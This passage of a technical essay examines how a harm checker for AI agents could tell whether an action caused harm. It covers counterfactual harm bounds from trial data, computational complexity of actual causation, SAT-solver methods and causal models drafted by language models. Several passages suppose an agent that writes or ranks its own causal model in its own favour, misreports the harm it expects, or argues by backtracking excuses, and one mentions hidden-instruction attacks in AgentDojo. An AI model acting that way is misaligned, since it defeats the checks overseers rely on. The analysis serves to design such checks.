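The upper limit holds because a treatment can kill only people who would have lived without it, and only people who die on it. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that every value between these limits is consistent with the data. A larger trial measures p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but the range remains. Kallus gives the example of a test of two versions of a website, in which half of the users shown each version click. The change might affect nobody, or it might cause half of all users to click and stop the other half from clicking.

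Doctors can give a patient with a chronic illness both treatments in turn and compare the outcomes, but they have to assume that neither the first treatment nor the passage of time affected the second outcome. They cannot use this method when the outcome is death.

### Which end of the range to limit

Suppose a checker forbids any treatment that kills more than 5% of patients. If the data only narrow h to between 0 and 20%, the checker's designers have to decide which end of that range to compare with the 5% limit.

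If the checker tests the upper end, it forbids both treatments, including the harmless one. In general, a treatment passes this test only if at most 5% of patients would live without it or at least 95% live with it. A drug that raised survival from 50% to 90% would fail, even though it would save at least 40% of patients. Because the default does no harm by definition, the checker would leave everyone untreated, and half would die.

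If the checker tests the lower end, it permits both treatments, including the one that kills 10% of patients. The lower end exceeds 5% only when survival is more than 5 percentage points lower with the treatment than without it. A checker that forbids only treatments proven harmful in a trial is therefore an interventionist checker with a tolerance of 5 points, whichever definition of harm its designers intended.

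The designers could instead pick a value inside the range by assuming, as Beckers and colleagues did for these treatments, that a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of the outcome without it. This gives h = 50% × 20% = 10% for both treatments, which happens to be right for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1.

### Patient characteristics

Knowing more about each patient before treatment can narrow the range. Kallus applies the limits separately to each group of similar patients and then averages over the groups:

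average of max(0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)) ≤ h ≤ average of min(p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x))

Here x stands for the characteristics that define a group. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old. Survival is 70% untreated and 95% treated for the young, and 30% untreated and 65% treated for the old. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. At most 5% of the young and 30% of the old can die from the treatment, so the upper limit falls from 20% to 17.5%. The lower limit stays at zero because the treatment raises survival in both groups.

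Other characteristics narrow the range much more. An example would be a blood test result that could reveal one of the hidden traits in the model behind the two treatments, namely robustness (recovering without treatment), resistance to treatment 1 or allergy to treatment 2.

| What the test detects | Range of h for treatment 1 | Range of h for treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% |
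| Resistance to treatment 1 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% |
| Allergy to treatment 2 | 0 to 20% | Exactly 10% |
| Robustness | Exactly 0 | Exactly 10% |

A test for allergy is enough to show that treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Every allergic patient dies on it, every other patient lives, and half of the allergic patients would have lived untreated. A test for resistance can't show whether treatment 1 harms anyone, even though resistance is why the treatment fails. Half of resistant patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it, but the trial can't show whether these are the same patients. A test for robustness shows that they are.

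Kallus's first theorem shows that the data determine h exactly only if, in almost every group, everyone has the same outcome with the treatment or everyone has the same outcome without it. That is rare in medicine but common in engineering. When the hospital's generator is on, the ward always stays lit, so the agent could have avoided every blackout that happens with the generator off. If the ward goes dark on 5% of nights with the generator off, h is exactly 5%. If the generator also failed on 1% of nights when it was left on, h would be between 4% and 5%. In general, the range is never wider than the failure rate of the default. A constraint on an agent that controls reliable equipment can therefore use the counterfactual definition with ordinary test data, but a constraint on a medical agent usually can't.

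Kallus also considers a policy that gives each group whichever treatment works better for it on average. For that policy, the lower limit on the share of people who would have done better on the other treatment is always zero, so no amount of data on those groups can prove that the policy made anyone worse off. The data generally can't rule this out either.

The limits depend on estimates of the survival rates in each group, which are hard to make when there are many characteristics. Kallus's method is designed to give valid limits even when most of these estimates are wrong, though the limits are then wider than necessary. A checker that tests the upper limit would therefore err on the side of caution.

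### Records of what people choose

Researchers can also narrow the range by combining a trial with records of ordinary practice. Mueller and Pearl do this in their example of the drug for a deadly disease, using statistical results that Tian and Pearl published in 2000. In the example, 49% of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it, so the trial alone puts h between 0 and 21% for both men and women. Adding the survey of what people chose and how they fared narrows h to a single value for each sex.

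When women choose for themselves, 70% take the drug and 27% of those survive, which is about 19% of all women. In the trial, 49% of women survive on the drug. The remaining 30 percentage points must come from women who would avoid the drug if given the choice, and since only 30% of women would avoid it, all of them would survive on it. Without the drug, 21% of women survive in the trial. When women choose for themselves, 30% avoid the drug and 70% of those survive, which is also 21% of all women, so no woman who chooses the drug would survive without it. The drug therefore kills no women in either group. By the same calculation, it kills exactly 21% of men.

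In effect, this is Kallus's formula with one more characteristic, the treatment the person would have chosen. Researchers can't see this characteristic in the trial, but they can work out each group's survival rate from the two data sets together. Adding it narrows the range only if choices reflect something about the patient that nobody recorded, such as an earlier bad reaction. If people choose at random, the groups have the same survival rates and the range stays as it was. Logs from a program that chooses treatments using only recorded characteristics don't narrow the range either.

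### When the two views of harm agree

The proof by Sarvet and Stensrud that the two views detect harm in the same cases is the first of three formal results in their rejoinder. All three assume that researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data:

1. With a trial alone, the lower limit on the share of patients killed is above zero exactly when the treatment raises the average death rate. With records of choices as well, it is above zero exactly when the treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.
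2. A trial alone fixes the share killed exactly only if everyone lives or everyone dies in one arm of the trial. With records of choices, this must hold separately among those who would choose the treatment and those who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud take this result from Dawid and Senn.
3. If the data fix the share killed exactly and it is above zero, then in each of these two groups the treatment either kills nobody or saves nobody.

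The third result greatly weakens the case for knowing the exact number. Whenever it can be calculated from the data, a doctor who knows what the patient would have chosen can treat or withhold treatment with no risk of choosing wrongly. The data give only a range in the cases where the number would be useful for weighing deaths against lives saved.

But the first result concerns only whether the data prove harm, not whether harm occurs or how much. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients, and neither analysis detects this from the trial. If survival falls from 50% to 40%, both analyses detect harm, but an interventionist reports a loss of 10 points, while the share killed could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The result also doesn't cover proofs of safety. An interventionist finds that the drug helps women on average, whichever choice they would have made. The counterfactual analysis also shows that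 it kills no women, because the upper limit is zero. A rule against causing harm needs this second kind of finding, which averages can provide only if we work out what they imply about pairs of outcomes.

### Assumptions and known mechanisms

Researchers sometimes narrow the range by assuming that a treatment never hurts anyone. Then h is zero and the treatment saves exactly 80% − 50% = 30%. The assumption is useful for estimating benefits, but it can't be used to check a harm constraint because it already rules out harm. Data can refute the assumption if some group does worse with the treatment, but can confirm it only when the upper limit on h is zero.

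A weaker assumption is that patients who would live untreated are at least as likely as anyone else to live on the treatment. Then at most 20% of them die on it, so h is at most 50% × 20% = 10%. The assumption is often plausible, since healthier people tend to do better with or without treatment, but an allergy to the treatment that is more common among healthier people would make it false.

No such assumption is necessary with a full causal model. In that case, the probability that a person would live if untreated and die if treated is the total probability of the contexts in which both are true. Software comes closest to this. An engineer can restore a program to a saved state, run it with and without an agent's change using the same inputs and random numbers, and observe both outcomes. This method stops working when the effects extend outside the program, for example when they depend on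 how a user reacts.

A simulator of patients can match a trial's survival rates without showing how many patients the treatment kills. Suppose two simulators each give every patient a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient survives untreated if the number is below 0.5. In one simulator, a treated patient survives if the number is below 0.8. In the other, a treated patient survives if it is above 0.2. Both give survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it, so both match the trial. But if we run each patient with and without treatment, using the same number both times, the treatment kills nobody in the first simulator and 20% of patients in the second. A world model that an AI system has learned from survival records has the same problem.

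### Direct and indirect harm

The range can be much wider when the question is how a treatment caused harm. Yan and colleagues separate direct harm from harm through a mediator, an intermediate step such as a drug's toxicity. Y(a, M(a′)) denotes a person's outcome under treatment a when the mediator has the value it would have had under treatment a′, where a and a′ are 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment.

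- Direct harm: Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)). The treatment makes the person worse off even with the mediator kept at its untreated level.
- Indirect harm: Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)). The change in the mediator makes a treated person worse off.
- Total harm: Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0)).

The share of people who suffer total harm isn't the sum of the shares who suffer direct and indirect harm. In one of their examples, the treatment's direct effect hurts half of the population and helps the other half, and the indirect effect through the mediator cancels the direct effect in both groups. Half the people suffer direct harm and the other half suffer indirect harm, but total harm is zero because everyone ends up where they would have been untreated.

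For outcomes on a continuous scale, the limits come from comparing two distributions at every possible score. If 40% of people would score below 10 in one situation and 25% in the other, at least 15% must be worse off in the first. The lower limit is the largest such gap at any score. The upper limit is 100% minus the largest gap in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues, like Kallus, compute these gaps for each kind of person before averaging, which can only tighten the range. They also need to know how people would fare if they were treated but the mediator stayed as it would be without treatment, a combination that nobody experiences. To infer this, they assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee that, because nobody randomises the mediator.

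They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. The outcome was the adults' psychological distress, and the mediator was the level of poverty in their neighbourhoods. Earlier studies found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average.

| Type of harm | Estimated share of adults worse off | Allowing for sampling error |
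|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0 to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

The range for indirect harm is almost useless. Yan and colleagues suggest that a policymaker could maximise average benefit while keeping indirect harm below a limit, but on these data any limit below 94% on the upper end of the range would rule out the vouchers.

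The lower limit on total harm is striking for a programme that helped on average, and I would want it confirmed before relying on it.

A simpler estimator gives only 13% on the same data, so the figure depends heavily on the method. In simulations where the true share was known, the corrected method was more accurate than the simple one, and its ranges always contained the true share. The claim can also be tested directly. A lower limit this high requires that vouchers clearly worsened the spread of outcomes for some identifiable kinds of adult, which can be checked by comparing outcomes within each kind, without counterfactuals.

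### What an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects

An agent's degree of blame depends on how much harm it expected, and an agent that writes its own causal model might not report this honestly. An observer could try to infer this expectation from the agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watches it. The paper calls such an agent *grounded*. It also assumes that the observer has unlimited data on the agent's decisions and their results.

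In that setting, the observer knows which survival rates the agent expects, but not how the agent pairs the outcomes. The harm it expects therefore has the same limits as before, 0 to 20% for rates of 50% and 80%. (The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 50%, which is the range for people who live either way. The limits above follow from the paper's own definition of harm.)

In a new setting, the observer can infer much less. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses whether to treat patients, and 60% do well with treatment and 40% without. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. The AI's makers then consider using it for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The observer knows the results for the 40% already at that level. All of them do well if treated and half do well if not, so treating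 them raises the share of all patients who do well by 20 percentage points. The observer has no data on how the other 60% would respond at that level, so treatment might help all of them or hurt all of them. The overall effect of treatment could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 40 points to a gain of 80.

The paper gives two internal models that fit everything the observer has seen. Solving their equations for harm, with no treatment as the default, gives these figures:

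| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do well in the original setting, treated / untreated | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Harmed by treatment in the original setting | 20% | 20% |
| Do well in the new setting, treated / untreated | 80% / 20% | 40% / 80% |
| Harmed by treatment in the new setting | 0% | 60% |

An agent with model 1 and an agent with model 2 behave identically until the setting changes. The first would then treat the new patients and expect to harm none of them. The second would expect treatment to harm most of them, and would withhold it if its only goal were the best average outcome.

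The paper proves exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting that fixes some variables at known values. Roughly, the new conditions must already have been common enough in the original setting that the unknown cases can't reverse the comparison between decisions. Watching the agent in several settings can narrow the limits on that comparison. If the observer knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, no decision can be ruled out. The advantage of one decision over another could then be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the harm that the agent expects could be anything from none to certain harm for everyone.

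These limits apply when behaviour is the only evidence. If developers can inspect the agent's causal model, or supply it themselves, they can use it to calculate expected harm in any setting it covers. The model may still be wrong about the patients, since both models in the example fit the original data perfectly.

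## Computing the verdict and building the model

Even if everyone accepts the same causal model, default and context, the checker must still compute whether the agent's action causes the harm. A simple program could take decades to do this for a model with 50 variables.

### What the checker has to search

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the checker looks for a set of variables to hold at their actual values so that undoing the agent's action removes the outcome. Each variable is either held or left to follow its equation, so n variables give 2ⁿ sets to try. The original and updated versions also let the checker hold a variable at a value other than its actual one. Each two-valued variable then has three options, so n of them give 3ⁿ combinations.

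| Two-valued variables the checker could hold | Modified version | Original and updated versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 7.2 × 10²³ |

A program that tests a million sets a second takes one second for 20 variables and about 36 years for 50. The older versions require even more computation than the table shows, because part (b) can add up to 2ⁿ tests for each combination that removes the outcome.

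If the candidate cause is a group of events, the checker must also confirm that no smaller group within it passes the same test. Suppose the candidate is that Suzy and Billy both threw. Undoing both throws saves the bottle, but so does undoing Suzy's throw alone if the checker holds fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, so the pair is not a cause. A group of ten events contains 1,022 smaller groups, and each needs its own search for variables to hold fixed.

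### How hard each version is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows in the worst case as the input gets larger. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, although finding the proof may take a very long time. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof.

Under the modified definition, a group of events can be proved to pass AC2 by giving a set of variables to hold fixed and an alternative value for each event in the group. The checker solves the equations once and sees whether the outcome disappears, so AC2 is in NP. A group can be proved to fail AC3 by giving a smaller group that passes AC2, along with the same kind of proof for that group, so AC3 is in co-NP. The class DP contains problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. Halpern proves that testing for a cause under the modified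 definition is *DP-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in DP.

| Version | Complexity of testing a candidate cause |
|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | DP-complete, or NP-complete if the candidate is a single event |

Σ₂ᴾ is one level harder than NP. A proposed answer is no longer quick to check, because part (b) must hold for every subset of the variables, and checking this is itself a co-NP problem. In the original version every cause is a single event, so AC3 adds nothing. The updated version allows groups of events, so the checker needs both a Σ₂ᴾ search and an equally difficult proof that no smaller subset of the group would qualify.

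Halpern shows that checking whether even a single event is a cause can be hard, by turning *satisfiability* into a question about causes. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a logical formula over yes-or-no variables true. In his model, X₀ is 0, each of X₁ to Xₙ copies X₀, and Y is 1 exactly when X₀ is 1 and the formula is true, so every variable is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 causes Y = 0, the checker sets X₀ to 1, which turns X₁ to Xₙ to 1 except those it holds at 0. The formula treats the held variables as false and the rest as true. X₀ = 0 is therefore a cause exactly when some choice of variables to hold makes the formula true, so a program that always found causes quickly could also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Nobody has found such a program, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

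A harm constraint also has to cover actions that are only part of a cause, which removes some of the modified version's advantage. The checker must search for the other members of the group and, for each candidate group, prove that no smaller group works. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, so in the worst case it may be no easier than the original test.

### Handing the search to a solver

Programs called satisfiability solvers are very good at many formulas that arise in practice, despite the bad worst case. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate the modified AC2 into one formula, for models whose variables all have two values. The formula requires four things:

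- The outcome does not happen.
- The context is the actual one.
- The candidate cause has the opposite of its actual value.
- Every other variable either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

The last requirement lets the solver choose which variables to hold at their actual values, so nobody has to list the sets. When the candidate cause is Suzy's throw, the solver finds a solution in which Billy throws, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Billy's miss violates its equation, but the formula allows this because he did miss. When the candidate is Billy's throw, Suzy's throw and hit must stay at 1, so the bottle breaks and the formula has no solution.

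Testing AC3 this way means listing every solution, which can be slow. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, instead have the solver find a solution that changes as few of the candidate events as possible. If it has to change all of them, the group is minimal. Otherwise, the events it changed are a smaller cause. They tried two kinds of solver, and the faster one used *MaxSAT*, a variant of satisfiability in which the solver may break some requirements for a penalty.

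| Model | Two-valued variables | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a company's encryption key, three suspects | 36 | Check a candidate | Under 1 millisecond; trying every set did not finish |
| Mid-air collision over Germany, 2002 | 95 | Check a candidate | Under 1 second |
| Artificial tree joined to a random model | 4,103 | Find the smallest cause within a candidate group | About 2 seconds |
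| Key theft, large company | 7,150 | Find the smallest cause within a candidate group | 71 seconds |
| Key theft, large company | 6,600 | Find a cause with no candidate | About 23 minutes |
| Key theft, large company | 7,150 | Find a cause with no candidate | Ran out of memory |

These times don't contradict the complexity results, which concern the worst case. The largest models are also easier to solve than their size suggests, because they repeat one pattern for each employee or come from a random generator. A model with a few hundred densely interdependent variables could still be too hard for the solver.

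Searching for a cause without a candidate is slow and, for a harm check, risky. When the program searched for a cause of the bottle breaking, it returned Suzy's rock hitting the bottle. That is correct, but her throw is an equally good cause, and a checker that only scanned the output for an agent's action would miss the throw. The checker should therefore always supply the agent's action as the candidate.

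Each running time in the table also covers only one context, while a constraint on future actions requires the probability of harm over many. A checker that sampled 10,000 contexts would take about nine seconds at the speed of the 36-variable model and more than eight days at 71 seconds per context.

### Whether models of harm are small

The model of the 2002 collision has 95 factors, far too many for a program to try every possibility, but a solver handles it in under a second. Beckers and colleagues expected models of harm to be small enough to check exhaustively. Although this one is not, their conclusion that complexity will rarely matter still holds, at least for two-valued models.

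Richens and colleagues' objection about continuous doses and outcomes is weaker against the modified definition than against the older ones. The modified definition holds variables fixed only at their actual values, so a continuous variable adds no more sets to check than a two-valued one. The agent does have infinitely many alternative actions, and the checker has to find the best one for each set. In Richens and colleagues' drug model, no variable lies between the dose and the outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed. The checker only needs a routine calculation to find the dose that would have suited the patient best.

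A continuous model with many intermediate variables is harder, since it needs a separate optimisation for each set and the solvers above accept only two-valued variables. Engineers could round each quantity to one of a few values, but would then have to check that a different choice of values gives the same verdict.

### Models from code and from logs

Hardware engineers already use actual causation every day, on models that nobody writes by hand. In *model checking*, a program tests a chip design against a formal specification and, if the design fails, prints a sequence of signals that shows the failure. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a tool in IBM's RuleBase system that treats each signal in each clock cycle as a variable and marks the causes of the failure with red dots. The tool finds approximate causes in a single pass, and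 Chockler reports that they match the exact causes on all but contrived examples.

This works without a model of the chip because the specification defines failure and the tool doesn't need equations linking the signals. No such specification exists for a hospital's patients.

These engineers also check whether a specification passes trivially, as "every request gets a reply" does in a system that never sends a request. Chockler quotes engineers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications passed trivially in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem. A harm checker could run a similar test and refuse to approve an action if no available action changes anyone's wellbeing in the model. That would catch a model that leaves out the ward, including one that an agent wrote in its own favour.

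Where no code exists, a program can learn to simulate a process from records. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) presents a method for finding the events in a business or medical process that led a predictive model to its forecast. Because it has no equations for the process, the method generates sequences similar to the real one, using a simulator that the user supplies or that a program learns from past logs. If a generated sequence changes the forecast, the events that differ become a candidate cause, which the method drops if a smaller set of differences has the same effect. On 22 datasets with sequences of up to 1,800 events, its explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those of two standard methods.

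The method finds causes of a forecast, which can be wrong about the patient. A cause counts as minimal only among the sequences the program generated. The method also considers only sequences that the process could produce, so it is of little use when an agent does something that appears in no log.

### Models drafted by language models

Language models could supply causal models for situations that no engineer has modelled. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) separates two skills this would require: finding causal relations that a text states or implies, and working out what would happen under an intervention. For example, an incident report may record that the storm darkened the ward but not what would have happened with the generator on.

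The evidence on the first skill is discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared causal graphs that models drew from academic writing with reference graphs. The best model's average F1 score was 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Every model had much lower recall than precision, so their graphs left out much of what was in the reference graphs. Giving the models the names of all the variables hardly helped. DeepSeek R1's score for the links between variables rose by only 0.042. In a harm check, omissions are worse than wrong additions because they are harder to detect.

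Another option is to skip the causal model and ask a language model for the verdict. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) tested this on a set of short stories with yes-or-no questions about causation and intention. With step-by-step instructions based on causal theory, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges 75.5% of the time and GPT-4o 74.1%. The average person scored 69.6%, partly because people were almost evenly split on some stories, and the best scored 100%. Newer models may well do better. But the test measures agreement with popular opinion, which can be more lenient towards an AI than towards a person.

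Other experiments found models both too ready and too reluctant to infer causation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models a classic psychological task about whether one event makes another more likely, and every model inferred causal links that the evidence did not support. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found that models with safety training often rejected valid causal links. It also found that larger models could do worse on ambiguous counterfactual questions, because they declined to commit to an answer. A checker that infers false causal links forbids harmless actions, and one that rejects valid links permits harmful ones.

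It is safer to have a language model draft the variables and equations, people correct them, and a solver compute the verdict. An auditor can then read the draft, an engineer can test it, and the same draft always gives the same verdict. Asking for several independent drafts would expose some omissions, but not those that all the drafts share.

### A harm rule that leaves "cause" undefined

Formal definitions of harm for AI agents do not always take up this work. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, study agents that damage the organisation that deploys them, for example by leaking its passwords. Let s₀ be the state of the world before the agent acts, s′ the state afterwards, and U the owner's utility. A sequence of actions causes owner-harm if and only if

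U(s′) < U(s₀), and for some action aᵢ in the sequence, cause(aᵢ, s₀ → s′)

They explain the second condition only by saying that aᵢ is a "proximate or distal cause" of the change from s₀ to s′. They give no test for either kind of cause, so two programs could apply the rule to the same events and reach different verdicts.

Filling in the but-for test would not be enough, because the condition applies to the whole change of state rather than to the loss. Suppose the owner's share price falls while the agent sends a routine invoice. The owner is worse off, and the invoice is a but-for cause of the exact state s′, which includes a sent invoice. By a literal reading, the agent has harmed its owner. Suppose instead that the agent steals $100 from the owner on a day when the owner earns $200 from other business. The owner ends the day better off, so the first condition fails and the theft does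 not count as harm. Comparing s′ with what would have happened under a default action fixes both cases.

The gap did not affect Zhang and Jiang's experiments, because their safety system never evaluates the formula. It combines 46 hand-written rules, a filter for trivial actions, a language model and six checks on files and sequences of actions. The system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for criminal help, but only 4 of 27 tasks in AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can turn an agent against its user. A language model with no special rules caught about 59% of the AgentDojo tasks.

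Zhang and Jiang trace many of the failures to missing context. A system that doesn't know whom the user asked to pay can't tell a payment to a thief from any other payment. A precise definition of "cause" would not supply the missing information, but a checker that used one could not run until somebody stated the default, which here is the payment the user requested.

### Causation without structural equations

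Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, propose a definition that needs no structural equations. It works with any system that can answer questions of the form "if this were so, would that be so?" A statement A is a cause of a statement B if:

- AC1′: A and B are both true.
- AC2′: there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
- AC3′: no statement that implies A, without being implied by it, also satisfies AC2′.

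For the bottle, A is "Suzy threw", B is "the bottle broke" and C is "Billy's rock didn't hit". C takes the place of the variables that the checker holds fixed. Halpern and Pass prove that if all the statements are conjunctions of facts of the form "this variable has this value", the verdicts match those of the modified definition.

The new definition can also handle statements that the old one cannot, such as "the agent or its copy switched the generator off". It can cover beliefs too, which would matter for an agent that does harm by misleading someone.

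A checker's verdict depends heavily on which statements may serve as C. If any true statement is allowed, including the one that linked the nurse's blue shoes to the blackout, AC2′ holds between any two true statements, as in Yablo's test. Halpern and Pass therefore define causation relative to a chosen language. A richer language also makes the search much longer. With five two-valued variables, there are 32 sets of variables to hold fixed, but about 2.1 billion logically different true statements.

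The proposal also still requires modelling. Without equations, it needs another way to determine what would have been the case. Philosophers in the tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis rank possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one, but writing that ranking would be as much work as writing a normality ordering. An agent that wrote the ranking could bias it in its own favour as easily as it could bias the equations.

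The definition also permits *backtracking*, which means supposing that the past was different in order to explain how the present could have been different. An intervention rules this out because setting the generator to "on" changes nothing that happened earlier. With backtracking, an agent could argue that it would have left the generator on only if the mains had looked safe that evening, in which case there would have been no storm and no blackout. Its action would still pass the test for causation here, but for the wrong reason. It could equally argue that it would have left the generator on only if the machine had been too faulty to be worth switching off, and then the ward would have gone dark anyway. The checker can block that excuse by holding fixed the fact that the generator worked, provided its language can express that fact. An intervention on the switch needs no such precaution,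 so a constraint on an agent's actions should keep using interventions.
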